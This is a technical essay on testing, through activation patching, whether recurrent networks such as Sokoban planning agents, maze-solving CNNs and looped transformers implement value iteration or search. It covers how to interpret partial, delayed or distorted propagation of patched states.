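Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that path channels resemble a Q function, which is like a value map but has a separate value for each action. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the looser description "sort of a value function". The comparison partly fits. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation, both spread along possible routes, and the strongest direction determines the move. But there are large differences from the Bellman backup.

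| | Bellman backup | Path channels |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of spread | Against the direction of travel | Both ways along a route |
| Cost of distance | Every move lowers the value by a fixed rule | No cost per move |
| Choice at a state | Takes the best value and leaves the alternatives' values unchanged | The strongest direction suppresses the others |
| When a route fails | The next backup switches to the second-best action | Negative activation travels back until another route can grow |

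The experiment with two written routes bears on the second and third rows. With a penalty of 0.1 per move, six extra pushes make the longer route worth at least 0.6 less, so value iteration would select the shorter route once both had reached the target, regardless of which arrived first. The Sokoban network had already suppressed the shorter route. In this respect, its search is more like a race between frontiers, in which the order of arrival matters, than a comparison of returns.

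Activations do weaken with distance on very large boards, but this differs from discounting in value iteration. On a 40 × 40 board, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares and the agent failed. Fading does no harm in value iteration because the backup compares values however small they are, whereas an activation in this network has to stay strong enough to produce the next one. The researchers could fix the problem by multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, which raised the largest size the agent could solve on a family of zigzag boards from 15 × 15 to 25 × 25.

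Stronger multiplication caused a different failure, in which the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. A Bellman backup with γ below 1 can't do this because it is a contraction. The network's wiring doesn't guarantee that a patched activation fades. It may also persist or grow, depending on the weights and on which competing activations are present.

The network does produce one number for expected return, because its training method requires an estimate of future reward from the current board. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably gets this estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels. If it counts accurately, writing a detour of ten extra squares into the plan should lower the estimate by about 1, the penalty for ten more moves. But this would test only a single number for the whole board, computed from a finished plan, whereas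 value iteration derives the plan from the values.

### Filling dead ends in mazes

A network can solve many ordinary mazes without a value map, even though they look like a better place to find one. For *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a researcher at FAR AI took a recurrent convolutional network that Bansal and colleagues had designed in 2022 and retrained it on 9 × 9 mazes. During training, its output was scored after a random number of iterations, which encourages the network to produce a usable answer early. The researcher then ran it on a 33 × 33 maze and plotted its output at each iteration.

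These mazes have no loops, so exactly one path connects the start and the goal. The plots suggested that the network first marks obvious dead ends as negative and the start and goal as positive. Both marks then spread along the corridors. A junction stays unmarked until all but one of its branches are marked. It then becomes positive if any of those marks is positive, and negative otherwise.

This reading comes from the output of unedited runs on one maze, and the post describes it as a rough account. It predicts something that neither value iteration nor breadth-first search would. Suppose the start is next to a junction J with two other exits. One leads to the goal, eight cells away, and the other is a dead end three cells long. The marking reaches the dead end's last cell immediately, its middle cell after one iteration, its first cell after two, and J after three. If an experimenter marks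 the dead end's first cell as negative at the beginning, J should become positive after one iteration.

Lowering that cell's value can't affect J under value iteration, because J's best route leads the other way. Removing the cell from the frontier in a breadth-first search from the start affects only the cells behind it. If J were marked earlier, that would therefore support dead-end filling over both algorithms.

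This patch would not change the final answer, so a test of the output alone would not detect its effect. Dead-end filling also stores no distances, so a cell next to the goal and a cell 20 moves away have the same mark if both are on the path. Even an orderly spread outward from the goal would not be evidence of a value map.

### When a network recovers from the input

A more drastic patch replaces all of a network's features midway through its computation, for instance with those from another maze. If the network receives the original maze again at every step, it could still reach the right answer by discarding the foreign features and starting over, so a right answer doesn't by itself show that the network runs a robust algorithm.

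Recovery time helps distinguish the possibilities. A network that starts over should need about as many further steps as it needs on a fresh maze, whatever the replacement contained. Under value iteration, recovery time should depend on the replacement, because wrong values fade gradually and values that are nearly right need little correction. A breadth-first search that keeps its visited set shouldn't recover reliably, because a cell wrongly marked as visited never enters the frontier.

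Recovery alone also doesn't show whether the network was using its stored state before the replacement. To test that, the replacement must have a specific meaning, and its effects must appear before the network corrects it. For example, the replacement state could come from a donor maze that differs only in having its goal in the left branch instead of the right. If the next few decoded states first lead left and then return to the right, the network used the donor's state and later corrected it from the input. If they never lead left, the network may have ignored the replacement.

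Although the DRC network receives the board as input at every tick, erasing the information stored in its path channels made it fail on more than half of the boards it had solved. On difficult boards, the network seems to need more ticks to rebuild a plan than it gets before the next move.

### No direct test of a learned value map

None of these Sokoban and maze experiments overwrites a numerical value map and compares the following steps with Bellman backups. No one seems to have published such an experiment on any freely trained network, meaning one without the backup built into its architecture. Value iteration networks do have it built in.

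Sokoban is a poor place to look for a value map with one number per square, because the return depends on the positions of the agent and all the boxes together. Even on an empty 8 × 8 board, an agent and four identical boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways, but the map has only 64 entries. At most, it could hold the values for a simpler problem, such as moving one box while the others stay where they are.

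In a maze where only the agent moves, the agent's square is the whole state, so a value map needs only one number per square. The maze would need loops, with routes of clearly different lengths, because a network can solve a maze without loops by filling dead ends, without comparing distances. Training would also have to make distances matter, for example by requiring the shortest route from any square. An experimenter could then train a probe to decode the remaining distance at each square, change the network's encoded distance at one square in a corridor, and check whether the distances at the squares behind it change one after another and by the right amount.

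## How to read partial or distorted propagation

Few patched networks will match the predictions exactly. A change may stop after two moves, arrive a pass late or reach cells it should not affect. The algorithm itself may predict such a result, the patch or the readout may be faulty, or the network may be computing something else. The table lists the main possible explanations for each result and an experiment that distinguishes between them.

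| Result | Algorithm intact | Patch or readout at fault | Another algorithm, or none | Separating experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spread | A better route or a visited mark makes the change irrelevant | The state is decodable but not in a usable form | The network doesn't use the state | Patch where the algorithm must respond, then supply the state in a cleaner form |
| Spread stops or fades | Discounting, or a maximum that keeps the old value | The readout works only at some steps or places | Fixed lookahead of a few moves | Change the patch's size and location |
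| Original state returns | The next backup recomputes the value | An unpatched copy overwrites the patch | The network starts over from the input | Patch all copies, then swap the input |
| Early or late arrival | The network takes more or fewer hops per pass than assumed | The donor comes from a different stage of its search | Path merging | Patch at two different steps |
| Answer changes, intermediate states don't | Several hops happen inside one pass | The probe reads the wrong place, or the patch opens a dormant pathway | The patch carries a finished answer | Replace the whole vector, and use donors with different edges ahead |
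| Spread to the wrong places | The network stores its map at shifted positions | The patch carries other differences between the runs | Search in the opposite direction, or mere blurring | Use a donor with the same search state, then add walls and one-way edges |
| General disruption | The patched state is impossible, so the algorithm predicts nothing useful | Activations lie outside their normal range | A step-by-step computation with a different rule | Patch between real states that differ in one respect |

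### No spread

A patch that has no effect is evidence against an algorithm only if the algorithm predicts an effect. The experimenter should repeat the patch where the algorithm must predict one, such as in a corridor with no other route or at an unvisited node. If nothing spreads there either, the network may not use that kind of state, or the patch may have supplied it in a form the network can't use.

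Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, found a clear case of the second kind without patching in anything foreign. They trained a two-pass looped transformer on single facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, and on two-hop questions about the first group only. After the first pass, the model's output layer gave the correct intermediate entity a probability of essentially 1 in both groups. After the second pass, the model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first group, but only 8.3% of those about the second.

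The state after the first pass contained the intermediate entity, but mixed with a great deal else. Its cosine similarity to the entity's embedding (the vector the model stores for that entity) was only 0.327 in the first group and 0.266 in the second, so the embedding's direction accounted for about 11% and 7% of the state's squared length. This is enough for decoding, because the correct entity only has to match the state much better than the other entities do. But the next pass takes the whole vector as input, and in training it had mostly learned to look up facts from clean embeddings.

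Fu and colleagues then cleaned the state between the two passes, without any retraining:

new h = (1 − α) × h + α × normalized embedding of the decoded entity

Accuracy on the second group rose to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and accuracy in both groups approached 100% with α at about 0.5. The added embedding belonged to whichever entity the model's own output layer ranked first, so it gave the model no outside help with the answer.

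In a patching experiment, a state like this would pass the first check, because the readout would show the intended entity, but the patch would have no effect on later steps. The experimenter can test for this by patching in a cleaner vector for the same entity. A distance or a set of nodes has no embedding, but the experimenter can average the activations of many unpatched runs that hold the same state at the same step. If the change now spreads, the form of the original patch was the obstacle. This shows that the network can carry out the next step from a clean state, but not that it does so in ordinary runs.

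The form of the state can also explain smaller losses. When Massoli and colleagues patched chains of stored facts, they also tried inserting a representation of the target entity derived from other runs and aligned across passes. At the fourth pass, this raised the share of redirected answers from 79.1% to 84.0%. At the second, third and fifth passes, it changed the share by at most 1.4 percentage points.

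### Spread that stops or fades

Discounting shrinks a value change by a fixed factor per move, so doubling the change should extend its detectable reach by a fixed distance, about 6.6 moves with γ = 0.9, as long as no competing route interferes. If the network has only learned to look three moves ahead, the change would stop after three moves whatever the size of the patch. Moving the patch helps distinguish a limited lookahead, which stops the change at the same distance from every starting cell, from a better competing route, which stops it at the same cell each time.

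A readout can also make propagation appear to stop when it hasn't. In a separate experiment, Massoli and colleagues trained looped models on invented biographies and measured how well a stored fact could be predicted after each pass, compared with a uniform guess. For models trained only on the final answer, the model's own output layer was 1.2 to 94.1 bits worse than guessing after the first pass. A decoder fitted to that pass ranged from 0.6 bits worse than guessing to 5.3 bits better on the same states. An experimenter who used only the output layer would have missed most of what was readable early on, and could mistake a change that is still spreading for one that has died out.

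The simplest check is to measure how well the readout recovers known states at each distance and step in unpatched runs. If it fails at five moves in those runs, its failure there after a patch doesn't show whether the patch propagated. If it works in unpatched runs but misses the patched change, a larger patch and a longer run are worth trying next. In the chain experiments, a patch often hadn't reached the third entity after one pass, but most final answers still matched the patch.

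### The original state comes back

Value iteration restores a changed value because the next backup recomputes it from its neighbours. Networks that don't run value iteration may also restore a changed state, for reasons unrelated to backups. Some of these reasons fall under self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) study self-repair in language models.

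McGrath and colleagues separate self-repair from a similar-looking effect with a small model. An input u sets the output x of an early component, so that x = u in an ordinary run. A later component adds f, and the result is y = x + f:

- **Erasure:** f = −x, so y is 0 in every run
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, y was already 0 because the later component always removes what the earlier one wrote. Under self-repair, y stays at u because the later component compensates for the missing x. The two can be distinguished by checking the unpatched run. If the state disappears at the same step in that run, the network was only using it briefly.

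McGrath and colleagues wrote this rule for ablation, and it behaves differently after a patch. If the experimenter replaces x with a donor's value c, the result is c + u, a mixture of the new state and the old. To undo the patch completely, the later component would have to compute f = u − x. A network that tolerates ablation may therefore still respond to patches. To restore the old state, a network must also get u from another copy in its activations or from the input.

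**Duplicate copies.** When either of two copies can restore the other, patching just one has no lasting effect. Only patching both changes the outcome, so an experimenter who tests locations one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. To find candidates for a joint patch, the experimenter can decode the whole network just after patching one location and look for places that still hold the old state. In Massoli and colleagues' models, whether old states persisted depended on training. Earlier entities in the chain stayed decodable after later ones appeared in the model trained with six passes in every batch, but faded in the one trained with a varying number of passes. An old copy isn't necessarily in use, however, so the experimenter still needs the joint patch to test whether it matters.

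**Recomputation from the input.** Most of the networks in these experiments still have access to the maze, graph or list after the patch. One of the models in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* restored almost every overwritten answer within about one pass. It may have recomputed the answer from the list or recovered it from a copy elsewhere. The experimenter could distinguish these by replacing the original list, and any traces of it stored at other positions, right after the patch with a list that implies a different answer at the patched position. The model recovered a copy if the original answer returns, and recomputed the answer if the new list's answer appears.

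**Correction by the next layer.** In ordinary transformers, the next layer may cancel part of a patch even though nothing has gone wrong. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open language models, each layer tended to write a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The effect develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

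Patrawala and colleagues also found by intervention that a layer corrects more strongly when the previous layer contributes more. The correction fully cancels some directions and reinforces a smaller set of others. A patch to one layer's output could therefore lose much of its effect at the next layer, just as the unpatched output would. It makes more sense to patch the residual stream after the next layer, when the correction has already happened. This matters especially for prompts that list a graph, since numbers, brackets and line breaks were among the tokens with the most corrections. GPT-2 did not show this correction, so it probably does not explain the weak effects of patching in the Coconut models built on GPT-2.

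### Early or late arrival

A change that arrives earlier or later than predicted may still be following the right algorithm, but at a different pace. Training can alter that pace substantially even when the task stays the same. In Massoli and colleagues' four-pass biography models, facts were nearly as readable after about two passes as at the end when the models had memorized 20,000 people. With 100,000 people, reaching that point took almost all four passes. When the researchers instead trained models to answer after every pass, with a separate readout for each, the facts were almost fully readable after the first pass in all eight designs tested.

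The way the delay changes with distance is more informative than its average. Suppose the change should reach nodes one, two and three hops away at passes 1, 2 and 3. If it arrives at passes 2, 3 and 4, it spreads at the predicted speed, but the network needs one extra pass to take up the patch. If it arrives at passes 2, 4 and 6, it spreads at half the predicted speed. A constant delay suggests a problem with the patched state, which a cleaner or better matched donor may remove. If unpatched runs also take two passes per hop, the growing delay reflects correct propagation at a slower rate than predicted.

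Early arrival can also have more than one cause. The donor may have been further along in its search, or the network may cover several hops per pass. Path merging would also make the change arrive early, but then a later patch should spread faster than an earlier one. If the change reaches every distance at once, while unpatched runs reach those distances gradually, the patch may have carried more of the donor's later states than the experimenter intended.

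### A changed answer with unchanged intermediate states

The final answer may follow the patch even when the readout shows none of the predicted intermediate nodes. This is not a fault if the network covers several hops within one pass, and decoding after each layer instead of each pass may reveal the missing nodes. The readout may also be taken at the wrong position. In Massoli and colleagues' models, the output layer at the answer position ranked the starting entity or an early intermediate entity first in at most 6.7% of chains after any pass, but probes at the relation positions decoded these entities well.

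A more worrying possibility is that the patch changes the answer by a route that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues described this danger in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). A simple case needs two directions in the activations:

- Direction n varies with the search state, but later layers ignore it.
- Direction d never varies in ordinary runs, but later layers would respond if it did.

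Suppose n = 0 and d = 0 in the base run, while n = 1 and d = 0 in the donor run. Patching only along the diagonal between n and d sets both to 0.5 in the base run. The answer may now change because of d, although d was 0 in both runs. The diagonal seems to carry the search state because it varies with the state and affects the answer, but the variation comes from n and the effect comes from d, which are unrelated directions.

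A method that searches for the direction that best changes the answer is likely to find such diagonals if they exist. Replacing the whole vector exposes the problem, because it gives the base run n = 1 and d = 0 and the answer doesn't change. In the experiments on chains of stored facts, replacing the whole vector redirected the answer at least as often as replacing only the entity directions, which is evidence against an illusion of this kind. Massoli and colleagues also took these directions from probes that predict the entity, not from a search for directions that change the answer.

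Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected to the idea in *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024). They argued that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated their patches. The dispute is largely about what a successful patch along one direction proves. With a search algorithm, the experimenter can check whether the right intermediate nodes appear in the right order, as well as whether the answer changes. A dormant pathway might flip the final choice between two candidates, but it would be very unlikely to also produce the correct sequence of nodes.

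If the intermediate nodes stay the same at every layer and position with a working probe, the patch probably carried a finished answer. Patching from a donor with different edges ahead can confirm this.

### Spread to the wrong places

When the network changes cells or nodes that the algorithm would have left alone, the experimenter should first find out how much of the change comes from the patch itself. If a donor with the same search state but a different history causes the same unwanted changes, a narrower patch may remove them.

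The order in which the changes arrive can suggest what the network is doing. The experimenter measures the distance from the patch to each affected location in four ways: along the edges, against the edges, in grid squares and in prompt tokens. The distance that best predicts the arrival times indicates whether the change follows the graph forward, follows it backward, spreads across the grid or spreads through the text of the prompt.

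If an offset of a square or two is consistent and also appears in unpatched runs, it only reflects where the network stores its map, as in the Sokoban networks.

### General disruption and activations outside the normal range

Sometimes, after a patch, the network's states stop making sense or its answers become random. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common kinds of patches often create activations the network never produces by itself, even when every number in them comes from a real run.

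In their simplest example, the activations for one class of inputs fill a circle of radius r. The experimenter takes the horizontal coordinate from a point at the circle's right edge and the vertical coordinate from a point at its top. The combined point lies r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the circle's edge. Grant and colleagues prove that combinations like this exist for nearly every shape the activations might fill. The exception is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured such shifts in three popular intervention methods.

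A shift does not harm the computation if it occurs in directions that do not affect later layers. It is damaging when it activates parts of the network that are inactive in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that outputs class A whenever at least one of three hidden units is active. In ordinary class A runs, only the first or second unit is ever active. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B run makes the network output A, as intended. In one of the two cases, though, it does so entirely through the third unit, which no ordinary run activates, so the output fits the hypothesis even though the network produced it through a new computation.

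A patch's effects may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces class A when a separate context signal is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the patch, the signal must exceed 1 to produce C. A patch that works in every small maze could also fail in larger ones, so the experimenter needs to test it in varied surroundings.

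As a precaution, the experimenter can compare each patched state with unpatched states that have the same intended meaning, and check whether the patch activates any units that are silent in all of them. Using closely matched donors also helps. Massoli and colleagues tried donors that differed from the base run as little as possible outside the entity directions. At passes 2 to 5, the results changed by at most 0.8 percentage points, so mismatches in the rest of the vector probably weren't driving the redirection.

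Grant and colleagues instead modified a method that learns which directions to patch. They added a penalty for patched states that are far from the average of real states with the same meaning. In an artificial task with ten classes, this reduced a measure of the distance between patched and real states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Keeping the distance small reduces the risk of activating a silent pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

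The unpatched run also needs checking, because looped models can lose accuracy when they run for too long. One of Zhang and colleagues' models, which added numbers modulo 60 along lists of 32 items, got 75% of positions right after eight passes but only 5% after 48. Any patch made after the eighth pass and followed by 40 more would therefore seem to destroy the model's computation, even if the patch had no effect.

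If the disruption persists even when donors are closely matched and the reading is taken early, but it forms a damage cone, the network may be running a step-by-step computation with a different rule from the algorithm's.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

All these diagnoses rely on a map from activations to search states, and the more flexible the map is, the easier it is to find agreement. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task, including the algorithm's intermediate variables as well as its output. Agreement found with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

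The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then do the algorithm's computation in place of the network. It identifies the original input from the activations, works out what the algorithm would output after the proposed change, and selects activations that make the network give that output.

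Sutter and colleagues show that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, patches changed the output as the algorithm predicts in 100% of cases, even in models with random weights that couldn't do the task. Linear maps agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task.

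The same paper shows a limit of this flexibility. The agreement collapsed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the sentences used to fit the map. The map had learned how to handle particular names rather than where the network stores their order.

For a search algorithm, several restrictions together make agreement meaningful again:

- **A simple map.** A linear readout can't look up the input and run a search of its own. Linear maps sometimes score above chance on random networks too, so the untrained network remains a necessary comparison.
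- **Separate fitting and testing.** Sutter and colleagues' maps learned from the outputs that the algorithm predicts after a patch. Fitting the readout only to unpatched runs, and testing it on new layouts and node names, prevents this.
- **Predictions fixed in advance.** Before patching, the experimenter writes down which locations should change, at which steps and by how much, including those that should stay the same.

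Using a single map for all passes of a looped network would also help, since a separate map for each pass leaves more room for accidental agreement. But Fu and colleagues found that the form of a state can change between passes, and a shared map might then miss a real search. Limiting the map to linear functions carries the same risk, because networks may store some states non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between simplicity and accuracy here. In practice, success with a simple, frozen map is good evidence for the algorithm, but failure does not rule the algorithm out.

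### A raised value that reaches two cells and vanishes

To see how these checks fit together, suppose a maze network runs three steps before each move, like the DRC agents. At every step it receives a picture of the maze, which changes only when the agent moves. The maze has a corridor of cells numbered 1 to 10, with the goal just beyond cell 10. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. A longer side passage connects cell 3 to the goal.

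Right after the first step of a move, the experimenter raises V(6) from 0.656 to 0.81, the value it would have if the goal were three moves away. Value iteration predicts that cell 5 rises by 0.139 at the next step, cell 4 by 0.125 at the one after, and cell 3 by 0.112 at the third. The readout shows the first two changes and nothing in cell 3. Four explanations are plausible:

- **Fading.** The change reached cell 3, but the readout can't detect changes below 0.12.
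- **A losing maximum.** The network underestimates the length of the side passage and already values cell 3 at 0.590 instead of 0.478. The corridor now offers 0.590 too, so nothing changes.
- **An unpatched copy.** At the start of each move, the network reloads its value map from a second copy.
- **Overwriting from the input.** When the picture changes, the network rebuilds its map from the picture.

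A cheap first step is to repeat the patch one step later in the move. If a reload or a new picture wipes out the change, the change now has time to reach only cell 5. With the other two explanations, it still reaches cells 5 and 4. The remaining tests give these predictions for cell 3:

| Test | Fading | Losing maximum | Unpatched copy | Overwriting from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold V(6) at 0.81 | Rises by 0.112 and stays there | No change | No change | No change |
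| Raise V(6) to 1 once | Rises by 0.251 | Rises by 0.139 | No change | No change |
| Raise V(6) to 1 in both copies | Rises by 0.251 | Rises by 0.139 | Rises by 0.251 | No change |
| Raise V(6) to 1 and freeze the picture | Rises by 0.251 | Rises by 0.139 | No change | Rises by 0.251 |

The **held patch** tests for fading. Because the change in cell 3 now lasts, the experimenter can average many readings. If the readout's errors are independent, nine readings lower the detection limit from 0.12 to 0.04, and a rise of 0.112 becomes detectable. The nearer cells, 5 and 4, also help distinguish a losing maximum, where they rise and stay up, from a reload or a new picture, where they rise and fall again with every move.

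The larger change tests whether the corridor's value was losing the maximum at cell 3 to the side passage. Setting V(6) to 1 makes the value through the corridor 0.729, which is higher than the value through the side passage. Subtracting the rise at cell 3 from 0.729 gives the cell's earlier value, so a rise of 0.139 instead of 0.251 means that the network had valued it at 0.590. The experimenter can confirm this by blocking the side passage in both the base and the donor maze, which should make the difference disappear.

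If cell 3 doesn't respond even to the larger change, the experimenter looks for other places in the network that still hold 0.656 for cell 6 right after the patch, and patches them together with the original in a **joint patch**. The 0.251 figure assumes that the second copy goes through the same backups as the first. If the second copy only stores the map, reloading it restores the raised V(6) with the old values around it. The values of cells 5 and 4 then start to rise again without a new patch, which also identifies the copy as the source.

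The **frozen-input test** comes last. The experimenter keeps showing the network the picture from before the move. If the change now continues to cell 3, the new picture triggered the earlier overwriting. An unpatched run with the same frozen picture must keep its value map intact; otherwise, the freeze itself may have altered the computation. The joint patch has to come first because a new picture might also trigger a reload from the second copy.

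If the change still stops at cell 4 after all four tests, the experimenter can try the patch in other cells and mazes. A change that always covers exactly two cells, whatever its magnitude and timing, suggests that the network computes values only two moves ahead and has no rule for passing them further.
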